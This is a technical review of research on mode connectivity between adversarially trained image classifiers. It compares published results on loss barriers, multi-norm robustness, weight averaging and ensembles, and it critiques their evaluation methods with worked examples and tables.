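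The dips on the unaligned paths don't agree with the earlier paper, although Tatro and colleagues present them as agreeing. Zhao and colleagues reported a barrier in robust loss between two robust networks only on the clean-trained path, where the clean loss had no barrier. The mistake is surprising because Pin-Yu Chen and Payel Das co-wrote both papers. The table shows what each paper found between two adversarially trained networks.

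| Work | Networks and dataset | Order of units | Path trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | VGG, CIFAR-10 | Original | Clean images | Robust barrier, no clean barrier |
| Zhao and colleagues | VGG, CIFAR-10 | Original | Adversarial examples | No robust barrier |
| Tatro and colleagues | TinyTen, ResNet32, GoogLeNet, CIFAR-100 | Original | Adversarial examples | Dips in clean and robust accuracy |
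| Tatro and colleagues | The same | Aligned | Adversarial examples | Clean dip gone or much smaller, robust dip much smaller |

The second and third rows conflict, and a third paper gives some support to Tatro and colleagues. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) found that two adversarially trained networks are less connected in robust loss than ordinary networks are in ordinary loss, and that the path between them has to cross worse regions. However, even a small rise in loss along the path could make the networks "less connected" in this sense. Failing to find a better path also doesn't prove that every path has to cross such regions.

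The dataset could explain the conflict, since CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 and Zhao and colleagues tested no pair of robust models on it. But Tatro and colleagues also plotted their curves for CIFAR-10 and mention no difference in the outcome.

Network size is a more promising explanation. TinyTen has about 90,000 weights and ResNet32 about 470,000, whereas VGG networks have many millions. Wider networks are easier to connect, and in the experiments with ordinary training, alignment helped the small networks most. GoogLeNet seems to contradict this, because it has more than ten million weights and robust accuracy also dipped along its unaligned path. That dip may be due to incomplete training, since unaligned paths generally train more slowly and Tatro and colleagues stopped training the GoogLeNet paths after roughly 20 epochs because they had begun to overfit.

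Training schedules could matter for the other networks too. Tatro and colleagues say that they followed the earlier paper's scheme with an initial learning rate of 0.1, so the two schedules should have been similar. But the same schedule may not suit a different network, because the robust loss is harder to minimise than the ordinary loss. Liu and colleagues attribute this difficulty to sudden changes in the worst perturbation. Their example has a single weight θ, an input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)), and the attacker can change x by up to 0.6. The worst input is 0.4 when θ is negative and 1.6 when θ is positive. The slope of the robust loss therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as θ crosses zero, while the slope of the clean loss passes smoothly through 0.5. They also found that the minima of the robust loss get sharper as the attacker's limit increases, which probably makes it harder for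 a simple curve to stay at low loss.

Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the length of training matters. Without any alignment, their path between networks trained against different kinds of perturbation became smoother as they increased its training from 50 to 150 epochs.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues judged barriers by how much the loss and the attack success rate varied, while Tatro and colleagues looked for dips in accuracy. Neither paper gives a number for the barrier's height. A dip of two or three percentage points can look flat on a plot that runs from 0 to 100, so part of the disagreement may come from how the results were described.

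Narrow networks and incomplete training together are the most likely explanation, but the published results are not enough to confirm it. Testing it would require training aligned and unaligned paths for both VGG and ResNet32 until the robust loss stops improving, using the same dataset and several pairs of networks per architecture.

### Whether the barrier is an artefact of neuron order

Tatro and colleagues conclude that the robust barrier in the earlier paper is mostly an artefact of permutation symmetry. Their experiments support the narrower claim that much of the barrier on an adversarially trained path between small networks comes from the arbitrary order of the hidden units. The earlier barrier arose on a clean-trained path, and neither paper reports how aligning the hidden units affects such a path.

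There is also evidence against their conclusion. Zhao and colleagues removed the barrier between robust VGG networks without reordering the units, by changing only the images they used to train the control point. If the order of the units had been enough to cause the barrier, the barrier should have remained.

A robust barrier can occur without permutation symmetry. The two-weight classifier has no hidden units to reorder, yet there is a robust barrier on its clean-trained curve. Alignment may still help on clean-trained paths in real networks because it puts the midpoint of the initial straight line closer to a working network, but it does not steer the control point away from fragile solutions.

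Tatro and colleagues also describe the connection between robust networks as a new finding. Strictly speaking, they connected one network to a copy of the other with its units reordered. The copy computes the same function at a different point in weight space, so reaching the original would require a further path. For most purposes this makes no difference, because users care about the function and not the order of the units. But the VGG result, if it holds up, is geometrically stronger because it connects the original networks.

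### A midpoint better than both ends

The midpoint of the aligned ResNet32 path on CIFAR-100 had clean accuracy 5.3 percentage points higher than the endpoints and robust accuracy 1.3 points higher. For TinyTen, the midpoint of the aligned path also had higher clean and robust accuracy than the endpoints, while no network on the unaligned path improved on the endpoints in either. For GoogLeNet, both paths contained networks somewhat better than the endpoints, but these were near the ends of the paths.

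Tatro and colleagues suggest that the ResNet32 result may help to overcome the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A gain in both shows that a network of this size can do better than the endpoints. The trade-off concerns the best achievable combinations of accuracy and robustness, so improving on weaker endpoints does not test it.

The gain might also have little to do with the path. The midpoint has the weights ¼w₁ + ½θ + ¼w₂, and three things distinguish it from an endpoint besides its position:

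- It has had more training. Path training starts from two finished networks and adds many further epochs (100 in the earlier paper), beginning again with a high learning rate.
- It is an average of several sets of weights. Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, report that matching and averaging networks can itself add some adversarial robustness, even with only two networks, though they also found a large loss of performance.
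- Its endpoints may have trained for too long. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images can fall while the loss on training images keeps improving, which is called robust overfitting. A better midpoint might then only recover what early stopping would have saved.

The unaligned path is a partial control because it received the same additional training. For TinyTen, this training did not produce a better network, so more epochs of path training are not enough by themselves. But the comparison is uneven because an unaligned path starts with a midpoint that barely works. Much of its training goes into repairing that midpoint, while an aligned path uses the same epochs to improve a midpoint that is much better from the start.

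A fairer control would continue adversarial training from one endpoint for as many epochs as the path received, with the same restart of the learning rate. The midpoint should be compared with this control, the plain average of the two aligned endpoints, and the best checkpoint from each endpoint's original training. If the midpoint beat all of these over several pairs, the improvement could be attributed to the path. The checkpoint and the stopping time should be chosen on held-out images, since choosing them on the test set would favor whichever method has more candidates.

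Tatro and colleagues argue that ordinary training could in principle reach a network as good as the midpoint, but only with a well-chosen learning rate, so finding an aligned path can save some tuning. This would be useful if finding the path takes less computation than the tuning, but they do not measure that. The path method takes a lot of computation to produce one ResNet32, because it requires training two robust networks and then adversarially training a path between them.

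### Tests with stronger attacks

These results come from tests with PGD. AutoAttack came out in 2020, the same year as both papers, but apparently no one has published an AutoAttack test of a path adversarially trained against a single kind of perturbation, or a direct replication of either experiment. Later work has tended to build on the property. The main assumption of *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024), for example, is that mode connectivity extends to adversarial losses. Wang and colleagues list PGD and a variant that combines several norms among their evaluation methods, but not AutoAttack.

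Liu and colleagues' results suggest how much a stronger attack might change the measured error. They compared ten-step PGD with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Switching from ten-step PGD to the stronger variant raised the error from 56.22% to 58.65% for VGG and from 55.00% to 57.26% for ResNet-18.

A drop of this size along the whole path would not create a barrier, but it would matter if some networks lost more accuracy than others. For example, if a stronger attack lowered the ResNet32 midpoint's robust accuracy by two points more than the endpoints', the midpoint's 1.3-point gain would become a loss. Tatro and colleagues also give no standard deviation for this gain. The 5.3-point improvement in clean accuracy does not depend on the attack and is much more reliable.

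### Connecting an ordinary network to a robust one

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the mixed pair that a loss barrier always separates ordinary networks from robust ones, regardless of the loss used to train the path. Whether this is true depends almost entirely on how one defines a barrier.

Suppose the robust loss is 8 at the ordinary end and 2 at the robust end, and that it takes the values 8, 7.5, 6, 4 and 2 at five evenly spaced points along a path. The height of the barrier depends on the reference value:

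| Reference value | Barrier |
|---|---|
| Interpolated between the ends | 1 |
| Loss of the higher end | 0 |
| Mean of the two ends | 3 |
| Loss of the lower end | 6 |

*BUMP* (2026), a paper on straight lines between networks, measures barriers relative to the mean of the endpoint losses, but only for endpoints with roughly equal losses. Without this restriction, every path between endpoints with losses of 8 and 2 would have a barrier of at least 3, because the first endpoint is already 3 above the mean. Zhao and colleagues rely on flat loss when they say that the other two pairs have no barrier, but a mixed pair can never pass this test either, because its loss must change from 8 to 2 along any path.

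The interpolated value avoids this problem, but it depends on how t labels the points of the path. If the same five networks are placed at t = 0, 0.083, 0.333, 0.667 and 1, their losses match the interpolated values exactly and the barrier of 1 disappears, although the route through weight space is unchanged. A point on the path counts as a barrier under every labelling only if its loss is higher than the loss at both ends.

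By that stricter standard, an ordinary and a robust network can always be connected if the ordinary one has a robust loss above 2.3. The following path works for any ten-class network whose last layer is linear:

1. Shrink the weights and biases of the ordinary network's last layer to zero. All class scores shrink by the same factor.
2. Change all the other weights to those of the robust network. The scores remain zero, so neither these changes nor any attack affects the output, and the loss stays at log 10, or about 2.3.
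3. Increase the last layer's weights and biases from zero to those of the robust network.

In the first and third steps, the robust loss is a convex function of the scaling factor, for the same reason as with the linear classifiers in the previous section. It therefore never exceeds the larger of its two endpoint values in each step. In the example, the loss goes from 8 to 2.3, stays there, and then goes to 2, without rising above 8. With suitable spacing of t, the path has no barrier even relative to the interpolated value.

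This path is useless in practice, since the networks in the middle produce the same output for every image. It shows that an ordinary network's robust loss is so high that matching it means little. The same construction connects any two ordinary networks with high robust losses, so the absence of a barrier between them also means little.

A meaningful question is whether there is a path on which clean accuracy stays close to the values interpolated between its two ends while robust loss falls steadily from the ordinary model to the robust one. The path that Zhao and colleagues trained does not answer this, because they optimized it for low average robust loss, with no term for clean accuracy or a steady decline.

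One could plausibly build such a path in two parts. The first would start from the ordinary network and continue with adversarial training in small steps, which should lower the robust loss while keeping most of the clean accuracy. This leads to a different robust network from the intended one, but an adversarially trained path could then connect the two, as it did for the VGG pair. The methods work separately, but there seem to be no published measurements of the combined route.

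The path between two networks may be much simpler when they share earlier training. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) fine-tunes copies of a single robust classifier for other purposes, including accuracy on unmodified images, and then mixes their weights along straight lines to balance their strengths. The copy fine-tuned for unmodified images starts from the robust network's weights, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained the ordinary and robust networks in their mixed pair independently.

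## Connecting models trained against different kinds of perturbation

A network trained to resist one kind of adversarial attack can still fail against another. Training under an ℓ∞ limit, for example, gives little protection against ℓ1 attacks. Wang and colleagues connect networks trained against different attacks with an adversarially trained path, then search that path for a network that resists several kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, the networks they found did better than a single network trained against all the attacks at once, but they took more training, and a simpler fine-tuning method achieves much of the same gain.

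### Why robustness in one norm does not carry over

For a linear classifier, how far an attack can lower the margin depends on the norm that limits the attack:

- Under an ℓ∞ limit ε, the attacker shifts every input by ε, and the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.
- Under an ℓ2 limit, the margin falls by ε times the length of the weight vector.
- Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker spends the whole budget on the input with the largest weight, and the margin falls by ε times that weight.

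Relying on a few strong inputs therefore helps against ℓ∞ attacks, while spreading the weights over many inputs helps against ℓ1 attacks. Suppose an example has one strong input of 0.5 and 100 weak inputs of 0.05 each. Classifier A gives the strong input a weight of 1 and the weak inputs a weight of 0. Classifier B gives the strong input a weight of 0 and each weak input a weight of 0.1. Classifier C uses the average of A's and B's weights. All three have a clean margin of 0.5.

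| Attack | Margin of A | Margin of B | Margin of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, limit 0.08 | 0.42 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| ℓ2, limit 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| ℓ1, limit 0.8 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

A fails under the ℓ1 attack and B under the ℓ∞ attack, but C, halfway between them, withstands all three attacks. Researchers connect specialized models in the hope of finding a model like C. In this example, C's success depends on the attack limits. If the ℓ∞ limit is raised to 0.1, C's margin falls to −0.05 and it fails. The result also depends on the classifiers being linear. A linear classifier's margin under attack is a concave function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two classifiers gives a margin at least as large as the average of their margins. This is not guaranteed for deep networks.

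Real networks show the same specialisation. Wang and colleagues trained PreResNet110, a narrow residual network with 110 layers, on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 49.03% under PGD with that limit, 29.66% under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 1, and 16.61% under PGD with an ℓ1 limit of 12. A network trained under the ℓ1 limit barely resisted the ℓ2 attack, but one trained under the ℓ2 limit resisted the ℓ1 attack fairly well.

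### Two scores for several attacks

Two common scores summarise a network's accuracy under several attacks. The worst-norm score, which Wang and colleagues call diversified ℓp robustness, is the lowest of the network's robust accuracies, each measured over the whole test set. Union accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every attack.

An example with two networks and ten test images, numbered 1 to 10, illustrates the difference. The table lists the images on which each attack succeeds.

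| Network | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack | Worst-norm score | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1–4 | 3–6 | 5–8 | 60% | 20% |
| Q | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 50% | 50% |

P has the better worst-norm score, but it classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under all three attacks. The worst-norm score measures accuracy against an attacker who must choose one norm for the whole test set. An attacker who can choose a different norm for each image reduces P's accuracy to 20%, so union accuracy is the better measure of security. The two measures can rank networks in opposite orders, as here, although Wang and colleagues remark that they essentially measure the same quantity.

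*S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, points out that union accuracy can never exceed the worst-norm score. This gives a simple way to check published tables.

### Robust Mode Connectivity

Wang and colleagues' paper, since retitled *Bridging Models to Defend*, begins with the curve described earlier, which was trained on clean data. It joined a model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations to one trained against ℓ2 perturbations, and it was not robust to either attack.

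Their remedy, Robust Mode Connectivity, trains the control point under several attacks at once:

min over θ of E over t [ sum over norms i of max over δ permitted by norm i of L(φ(t), x + δ, y) ]

To find the perturbations, they use multi steepest descent (MSD), an attack and training method by Maini, Wong and Kolter. Earlier methods ran a separate PGD attack for each norm and then took the worst result or the average. MSD lets the norms compete at every step of a single attack. The rest of the training loop is the same as for a path trained against a single norm. Each step of the attack has three parts:

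1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current perturbation, and take a step uphill.
2. Project the result back into each norm's limit separately, which gives one candidate perturbation per norm.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss.

For example, if the three candidates at some step have losses of 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9, the next step starts from the second, whichever norm it belongs to. The perturbation can therefore move from one norm's permitted set to another's during the attack, but it always stays within at least one of these sets. Each step needs only one gradient, plus one loss evaluation per candidate.

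The stated objective sums the losses under all the attacks, but MSD trains only on the worst perturbation it finds for each image, so it does not quite minimise that objective. Training on the worst perturbation matches union accuracy more closely, because an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all three attacks.

After training the path, Wang and colleagues measured the robust accuracy under each attack at points along it and selected the network whose lowest accuracy across the attacks was highest. With an ℓ∞ endpoint and an ℓ2 endpoint, 50 epochs of path training produced a network with 48.19% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 48.63% under the ℓ2 attack. Compared with the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, it lost less than one point under the ℓ∞ attack and gained 19 points under the ℓ2 attack. Training the path for longer left the best score about the same. They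 also found paths containing robust networks on CIFAR-100 and with the larger WideResNet-28-10.

### A second round of training and connection

The second phase treats the selected networks as starting points for a new round. For three norms, it has five stages:

1. Train one network against each of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, for 50 epochs each.
2. Connect the ℓ1 network to the ℓ2 network, and the ℓ1 network to the ℓ∞ network. Train each path for 50 epochs against the two norms of its endpoints.
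3. Pick a network at random from the best region of each path.
4. Train each of these for another 50 epochs against the norm that its path left out. The network from the ℓ1–ℓ2 path gets ℓ∞ training, and the one from the ℓ1–ℓ∞ path gets ℓ2 training.
5. Connect the two results with a path trained for 50 epochs against all three norms, and select the best network on it.

Wang and colleagues reason that robust paths connect the minima of the loss, which makes it easier to move from a poor minimum to a better one. They do not test this intuition. For two norms, they compared starting the second round from one selected point with starting it from two. The best score was 48.80% with one point and 48.89% with two. They attribute the improvement to more diverse starting points, but the difference is nine of the 10,000 test images.

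Self-robust mode connectivity is a variant that requires less computation because it avoids training every endpoint from scratch. It trains one network against ℓ∞ perturbations, then makes two copies and trains them for five more epochs, one against ℓ2 perturbations and the other against ℓ1. Paths connect the original to each copy, and the second round continues as before.

The table gives results for PreResNet110 on CIFAR-10. For networks trained against two norms, the worst-norm score covers only the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, while union accuracy always covers all three.

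| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ PGD | ℓ2 PGD | ℓ1 PGD | Worst-norm score | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 85.00% | 49.03% | 29.66% | 16.61% | – | 21.85% |
| MSD, two norms | 81.61% | 48.57% | 45.92% | 35.64% | 45.92% | 34.37% |
| Path, two norms | 80.90% | 48.19% | 48.63% | 38.05% | 48.19% | 36.30% |
| Path and second phase, two norms | 81.36% | 48.89% | 49.03% | 38.83% | 48.89% | 36.86% |
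| MSD, three norms | 81.35% | 40.14% | 48.58% | 47.50% | 40.14% | 38.35% |
| Path and second phase, three norms | 81.76% | 46.21% | 51.86% | 46.23% | 46.21% | 41.47% |
| Self-connection, three norms | 80.39% | 46.10% | 48.92% | 46.39% | 46.10% | 42.03% |

In the first row, the union accuracy is higher than the accuracy under the ℓ1 attack alone, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The other rows do not have this problem.

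For three norms, the path method improves on MSD by 6.07 points in the worst-norm score but only 3.12 points in union accuracy. Much of the difference arises because MSD leaves the network weakest under the ℓ∞ attack, and the worst-norm score measures only accuracy under that attack. The path method raises ℓ∞ accuracy by six points and lowers ℓ1 accuracy by about one point. Average accuracy over the three attacks also rises, from 45.4% to 48.1%, so the method does more than shift robustness from one norm to another.

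In the last two rows, the full method has the higher worst-norm score, but the self-connection variant, which needs less compute, has the higher union accuracy.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The MSD baseline had 200 epochs of training. For the single path between two norms, the endpoints took 150 epochs each and the path another 50, which makes 350 in total. Wang and colleagues give the second phase as 200 epochs, but that figure assumes that networks in the same stage train in parallel. Adding up all the training gives a larger number:

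| Method | Training | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|
| MSD | 200 | 200 |
| Path, two norms | 2 × 150 + 50 | 350 |
| Path and second phase, two norms | 2 × 50 + 50 + 2 × 50 + 50 | 300 |
| Path and second phase, three norms | 3 × 50 + 2 × 50 + 2 × 50 + 50 | 400 |
| Self-connection, three norms | 50 + 2 × 5 + 2 × 50 + 2 × 50 + 50 | 310 |

Training the baseline for 400 epochs might not improve it, because of robust overfitting. As with the ResNet32 midpoint, a better control would continue training one of the specialists, here with MSD, for as many epochs as the path method uses. The paper has no such control, so it does not separate the effect of the path from the effect of the additional training.

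This control is more important because of where the best three-norm network lies on the path. At t = 0.93, the Bézier formula gives the nearer endpoint a weight of 86%, the control point 13% and the other endpoint less than 1%. The nearer endpoint had itself been trained against all three norms in turn, first on a path for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and then against ℓ2. The final connection may therefore have added only a little to a network that was already good. The table also has no result for three norms without the second phase, so readers cannot tell how much each part contributes.

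The path method also benefits from the choice of t. Wang and colleagues selected the best of many networks on each path and describe no separate validation images for doing so. If they chose t on the test images, the score is biased upwards. On 10,000 images, an accuracy near 48% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the best of twenty equally good networks with independent errors would score about 0.9 points too high on average. Neighbouring networks on a path make similar errors, which makes the bias smaller. A bias of this size could explain the 0.7 points that the second phase adds for two norms, but not the six-point gain for three norms.

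They also report no repeated runs. The test-set error does not measure how much the results would change with other random seeds, and the 2.27-point gain for two norms is small enough for that variation to matter.

The 2023 evaluation used PGD and MSD but not AutoAttack, and MSD was weaker than the three PGD attacks run separately. The best three-norm network had 44.75% accuracy under MSD but a union accuracy of 41.47%, so it classified at least 3% of the test images correctly under MSD but misclassified them under one of the simpler PGD attacks.

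### The later variants

*Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* answers two of these objections. Its method, Efficient Robust Mode Connectivity (ERMC), uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training. It trains one network against the ℓ∞ norm for 150 epochs, retrains a copy against the ℓ1 norm for 10, and trains the path between them for 50. The total is 210 epochs, close to the baselines' 200. The paper reports that ERMC takes about 36% less computing time than it would with separately trained endpoints.

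The reason for leaving out the ℓ2 norm is a theorem by Croce and Hein. If a linear classifier gives the right answer everywhere within an ℓ1 limit ε₁ and everywhere within an ℓ∞ limit ε∞, it also does so at every point that lies between points of these two sets. Together, these points form the convex hull of the two sets. The distance from the image to the nearest point outside the hull, measured in the ℓp norm, is:

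ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − β + β^q)^(1/q)

Here β is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. In these experiments, ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, so the ratio is 382.5 and β is 0.5. For the ℓ2 norm, the formula gives a guarantee of about 0.61, compared with 0.22 from the ℓ1 limit alone and 0.03 from the ℓ∞ limit alone. This is still below the ℓ2 limit of 1 used in the tests.

The argument also requires a flat boundary between the classes, but a ReLU network is linear only within each of many small regions of input space. It can therefore classify every point in both sets correctly and still misclassify a point between them. The theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee its result. In practice, the ERMC network did resist ℓ2 attacks, with 45.88% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 1.

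The paper also adds a stronger baseline, Croce and Hein's E-AT, which fine-tunes a robust network against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations. The number after ERMC is the number of networks from the path whose outputs the method averages.

| Method | Clean | Worst-norm, PGD | Union, PGD | Worst-norm, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 81.35% | 40.14% | 38.35% | 37.87% |
| E-AT | 79.30% | 44.07% | 41.08% | 41.41% |
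| ERMC-1 | 82.66% | 46.54% | 41.94% | 43.97% |
| ERMC-3 | 79.61% | 48.49% | 45.27% | 42.88% |
| ERMC-5 | 79.41% | 53.97% | 51.41% | 49.33% |

ERMC-1, a single network from the path, keeps its advantage under AutoAttack. It is 6.10 points ahead of MSD and 2.56 points ahead of E-AT, with higher clean accuracy than either and a similar number of training epochs. This is the best available evidence that the path itself contributes to this advantage.

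E-AT's union accuracy of 41.08% is only 0.39 points below that of the full three-norm method from 2023. Fine-tuning without any path therefore achieves most of that method's improvement over MSD in union accuracy, and about two thirds of its improvement in worst-norm score. ERMC-1's union accuracy is also less than a point above E-AT's. Wang and colleagues cited E-AT in 2023 but did not include it in their comparison.

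The results for several networks are less consistent. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* states that performance improves as the number of networks grows. This is true under PGD, but under AutoAttack the lowest accuracy falls from 43.97% with one network to 42.88% with three, then rises to 49.33% with five. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack also lowers the two ensembles' ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies by more than six points, but ERMC-1's by only two to three, so PGD overstates the benefit of combining networks. The paper reports union accuracy only for PGD and repeats the impossible union figure for the ℓ∞-trained network.

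ERMC's selection thresholds and choice of endpoints would benefit from further controls. The thresholds are 37% for ℓ∞ accuracy and 43% for ℓ1 accuracy, but the paper does not say which images they apply to. The two endpoints share 150 epochs of training, and networks that share this much training often have a low-loss straight line between them. Comparing the curve with the straight line would show whether the control point is necessary.

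*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) notes that most earlier methods select a single network from the path and waste the variety along it, and that training the path takes a lot of computation because each update needs attacks in several norms. It connects an ℓ1 specialist to an ℓ∞ specialist and uses networks from the curve as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which chooses among them according to the input. Specialists can be very weak outside their own norm, and an attacker who knows how the model chooses could try to steer an image to the expert least able to handle it, so the choice of expert has to be robust as well.

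### How the scores compare with other defences

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. It measures this accuracy with AutoAttack and corrects the figure when another attack lowers it further. In its table of April 2026, the highest corrected accuracy is 73.71%. The MeanSparse network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its unusual extra operation lowered this to 73.10%. The table below compares several of the ranked networks with the two PreResNet110 networks.

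| Network | Additional training data | Clean | ℓ∞ robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic images | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| PreResNet110, ℓ∞ training only | None | 85.00% | 46.02% |
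| PreResNet110, ERMC-1 | None | 82.66% | 44.88% |

ERMC-1 is almost 29 points behind the leader, but very little of this gap comes from training it to resist several norms. A network of the same design trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations scores only about one point higher. That design, PreResNet110, has fewer than two million weights, while the leading network has several hundred million and was trained on 6,000 times as many synthetic images as there are real ones in the CIFAR-10 training set. Even without additional data, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 score well above PreResNet110, and they have better training recipes as well as more weights.

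A high place in the ℓ∞ ranking is not evidence of robustness under other norms. Larger models and more data may improve robustness under every norm, but the ℓ∞-trained PreResNet110 kept just 10.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with the ℓ1 limit.

Recent multi-norm defences are a closer match, though they use different perturbation limits. *S2O* adds a penalty based on weight statistics to Jiang and Singh's multi-norm training method. It claims the best union accuracy for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at limits of 8/255, 1.5 and 12 for the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. The ℓ2 limit is 50% larger than in the path experiments, which also measured union accuracy with PGD instead of AutoAttack, so the results don't show which defence is stronger. A fair test would train the same network with each method and run AutoAttack in all three norms, counting an image only if the network classifies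 it correctly under every attack.

Certified defences, which prove that no permitted perturbation changes the answer, have even lower union accuracy. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) reports that a network trained with CURE-Max had 51.5% clean accuracy and 16.8% certified union accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ limit was 8/255, as in the path experiments, but the ℓ2 limit was 0.5 and the ℓ1 limit was only 1, a twelfth of the one in the path experiments. The 16.8% is a guaranteed minimum for those limits, while the 41.94% union accuracy of ERMC-1 is only an upper bound.

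## Averages and ensembles of connected models

The methods in the previous section search a path and usually keep a single network from it. One can also combine several connected networks by averaging their outputs or their weights.

| Use | Where the loss must be low | Networks run per image |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one network | At the chosen point | 1 |
| Average the outputs of k networks | At each of the k points | k |
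| Average the weights of k networks | At the average point, which may lie far from any path | 1 |

A curved path is enough for picking a network or averaging the outputs of several. Output averaging doesn't strictly need a path, since it also works with independently trained networks, but collecting the ensemble's members takes less compute when they come from a connected region.

Weight averaging needs linear mode connectivity, or something close to it, because the average of two networks is the midpoint of the straight line between them. In the two-weight example, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both output the correct value of 1, so the average of their outputs is also 1. But the average of their weights, (1.25, 1.25), outputs 1.56. Averaging more points from the curve only partly fixes this. The five points listed for the Bézier curve all have a loss below 0.0002, but their average, (1.125, 1.125),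 has a loss of 0.071 because it lies inside the bend.

When the networks are close together, averaging their weights gives nearly the same output as averaging their outputs. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) show this with a short calculation in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. Let w̄ be the average of the weights wᵢ, and let f be the network's output for some image. To first order, each network's output differs from f(w̄) by an amount proportional to wᵢ − w̄. The differences wᵢ − w̄ sum to zero, so the first-order terms cancel, and the gap between the averaged outputs and f(w̄) shrinks with the square of the distance between the networks. In the two-weight example, moving the networks to (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1) divides the distance between them by about eight and the error of the averaged weights by about 60.

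### Ensembles from a single training run

Fast geometric ensembling, which Garipov and colleagues proposed along with their curves, collects several networks in the time it takes to train one. It doesn't construct a path. It relies on the finding that a short walk through the low-loss region already reaches networks with usefully different predictions:

1. Train a network normally for about 80% of its usual training time.
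2. Raise the learning rate so that the weights move away from where they are, then lower it so that the loss falls again. One such cycle takes two to four epochs.
3. Save a copy of the network whenever the learning rate reaches its lowest value.
4. Repeat until the training time runs out, and average the predictions of the saved networks.

For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, this ensemble had a test error of 20.2%, compared with 21.5% for one conventionally trained network with the same training time. With three times as much training, its error fell to 18.21%, compared with 18.59% for three independent networks. On CIFAR-10, the independent networks did slightly better, with an error of 3.77% against the ensemble's 3.98%. Two members from the same run gave different predictions on 14.57% of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 19.97% for two independent networks. The ensemble's members are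 therefore less diverse than independent networks, but the same computation produces more of them.

Benton and colleagues build ensembles from their multi-dimensional low-loss regions, and report that these are more accurate than ensembles of independent networks and more robust to dataset shift. Such robustness is separate from robustness to attack, because under dataset shift the test images differ from the training images in ways nobody chose to fool the network.

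### Why attacks transfer along a path

Garipov and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that a path might also help against attackers if the defender answered each query with a different network from the path. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar defence, averaging the outputs of networks drawn at random from a clean-trained path between two ordinary VGG networks for CIFAR-10. The attacker computed adversarial examples on one of the endpoints and knew nothing about the path. Even so, the ensemble lowered the attack's success rate only from 85% to 79%. Ensembles from adversarially trained paths gave similar results.

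Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gain was so small because adversarial examples transfer, so an image altered to fool one network often fools similar ones. Networks on the same path are especially likely to be similar, since those near an end take most of their weights from that endpoint.

Linear classifiers show how an attack on one model can transfer to others. Suppose classifier A has 100 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1. Classifiers B and C have weights of the same size, and each matches A in 70 of the 100 signs. All three have a clean margin of 0.3 on some image, and the attacker may shift each input by up to 0.08. The best attack on A lowers A's margin by 0.8. On B, 70 of the shifts lower the margin and 30 raise it, so the margin falls by 0.32, to −0.02. C's margin falls by the same amount, so the attack fools both B and C, and averaging their scores does not help.

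If the clean margin is 0.5, the attack on A leaves B and C with a margin of 0.18. Their ensemble withstands this attack only because it targets A rather than the ensemble. If B and C match each other in 80 signs, an attacker who targets their average score can lower it by 0.64, to −0.14.

A proper test of a path ensemble would likewise run PGD on the averaged output, using a gradient that passes through every member. If the defender draws new networks for each query, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Zhao and colleagues report no such attack, so 79% is a lower limit on an informed attacker's success rate. The true rate for ordinary networks is probably much closer to 100%, since PGD fools each of them almost every time.

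Ensembles of adversarially trained networks have more robust members to begin with, but their robustness must be tested just as carefully, since tests with PGD overestimated the benefit of the path ensembles in the previous section. An attacker can also exploit connectivity by collecting many networks near their own surrogate network and searching for perturbations that fool all of them. Such perturbations should be more likely to transfer to a network the attacker cannot access.

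It is also unclear how best to train an ensemble adversarially. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* that adversarial examples aimed at the individual members are not the worst ones for the ensemble, while training on examples aimed at the ensemble leaves the members weaker and loses the benefit of combining them. Training many networks adversarially also takes a lot of computation. The paper instead proposes averaging the weights of one network during its training, which leaves only one network to attack.

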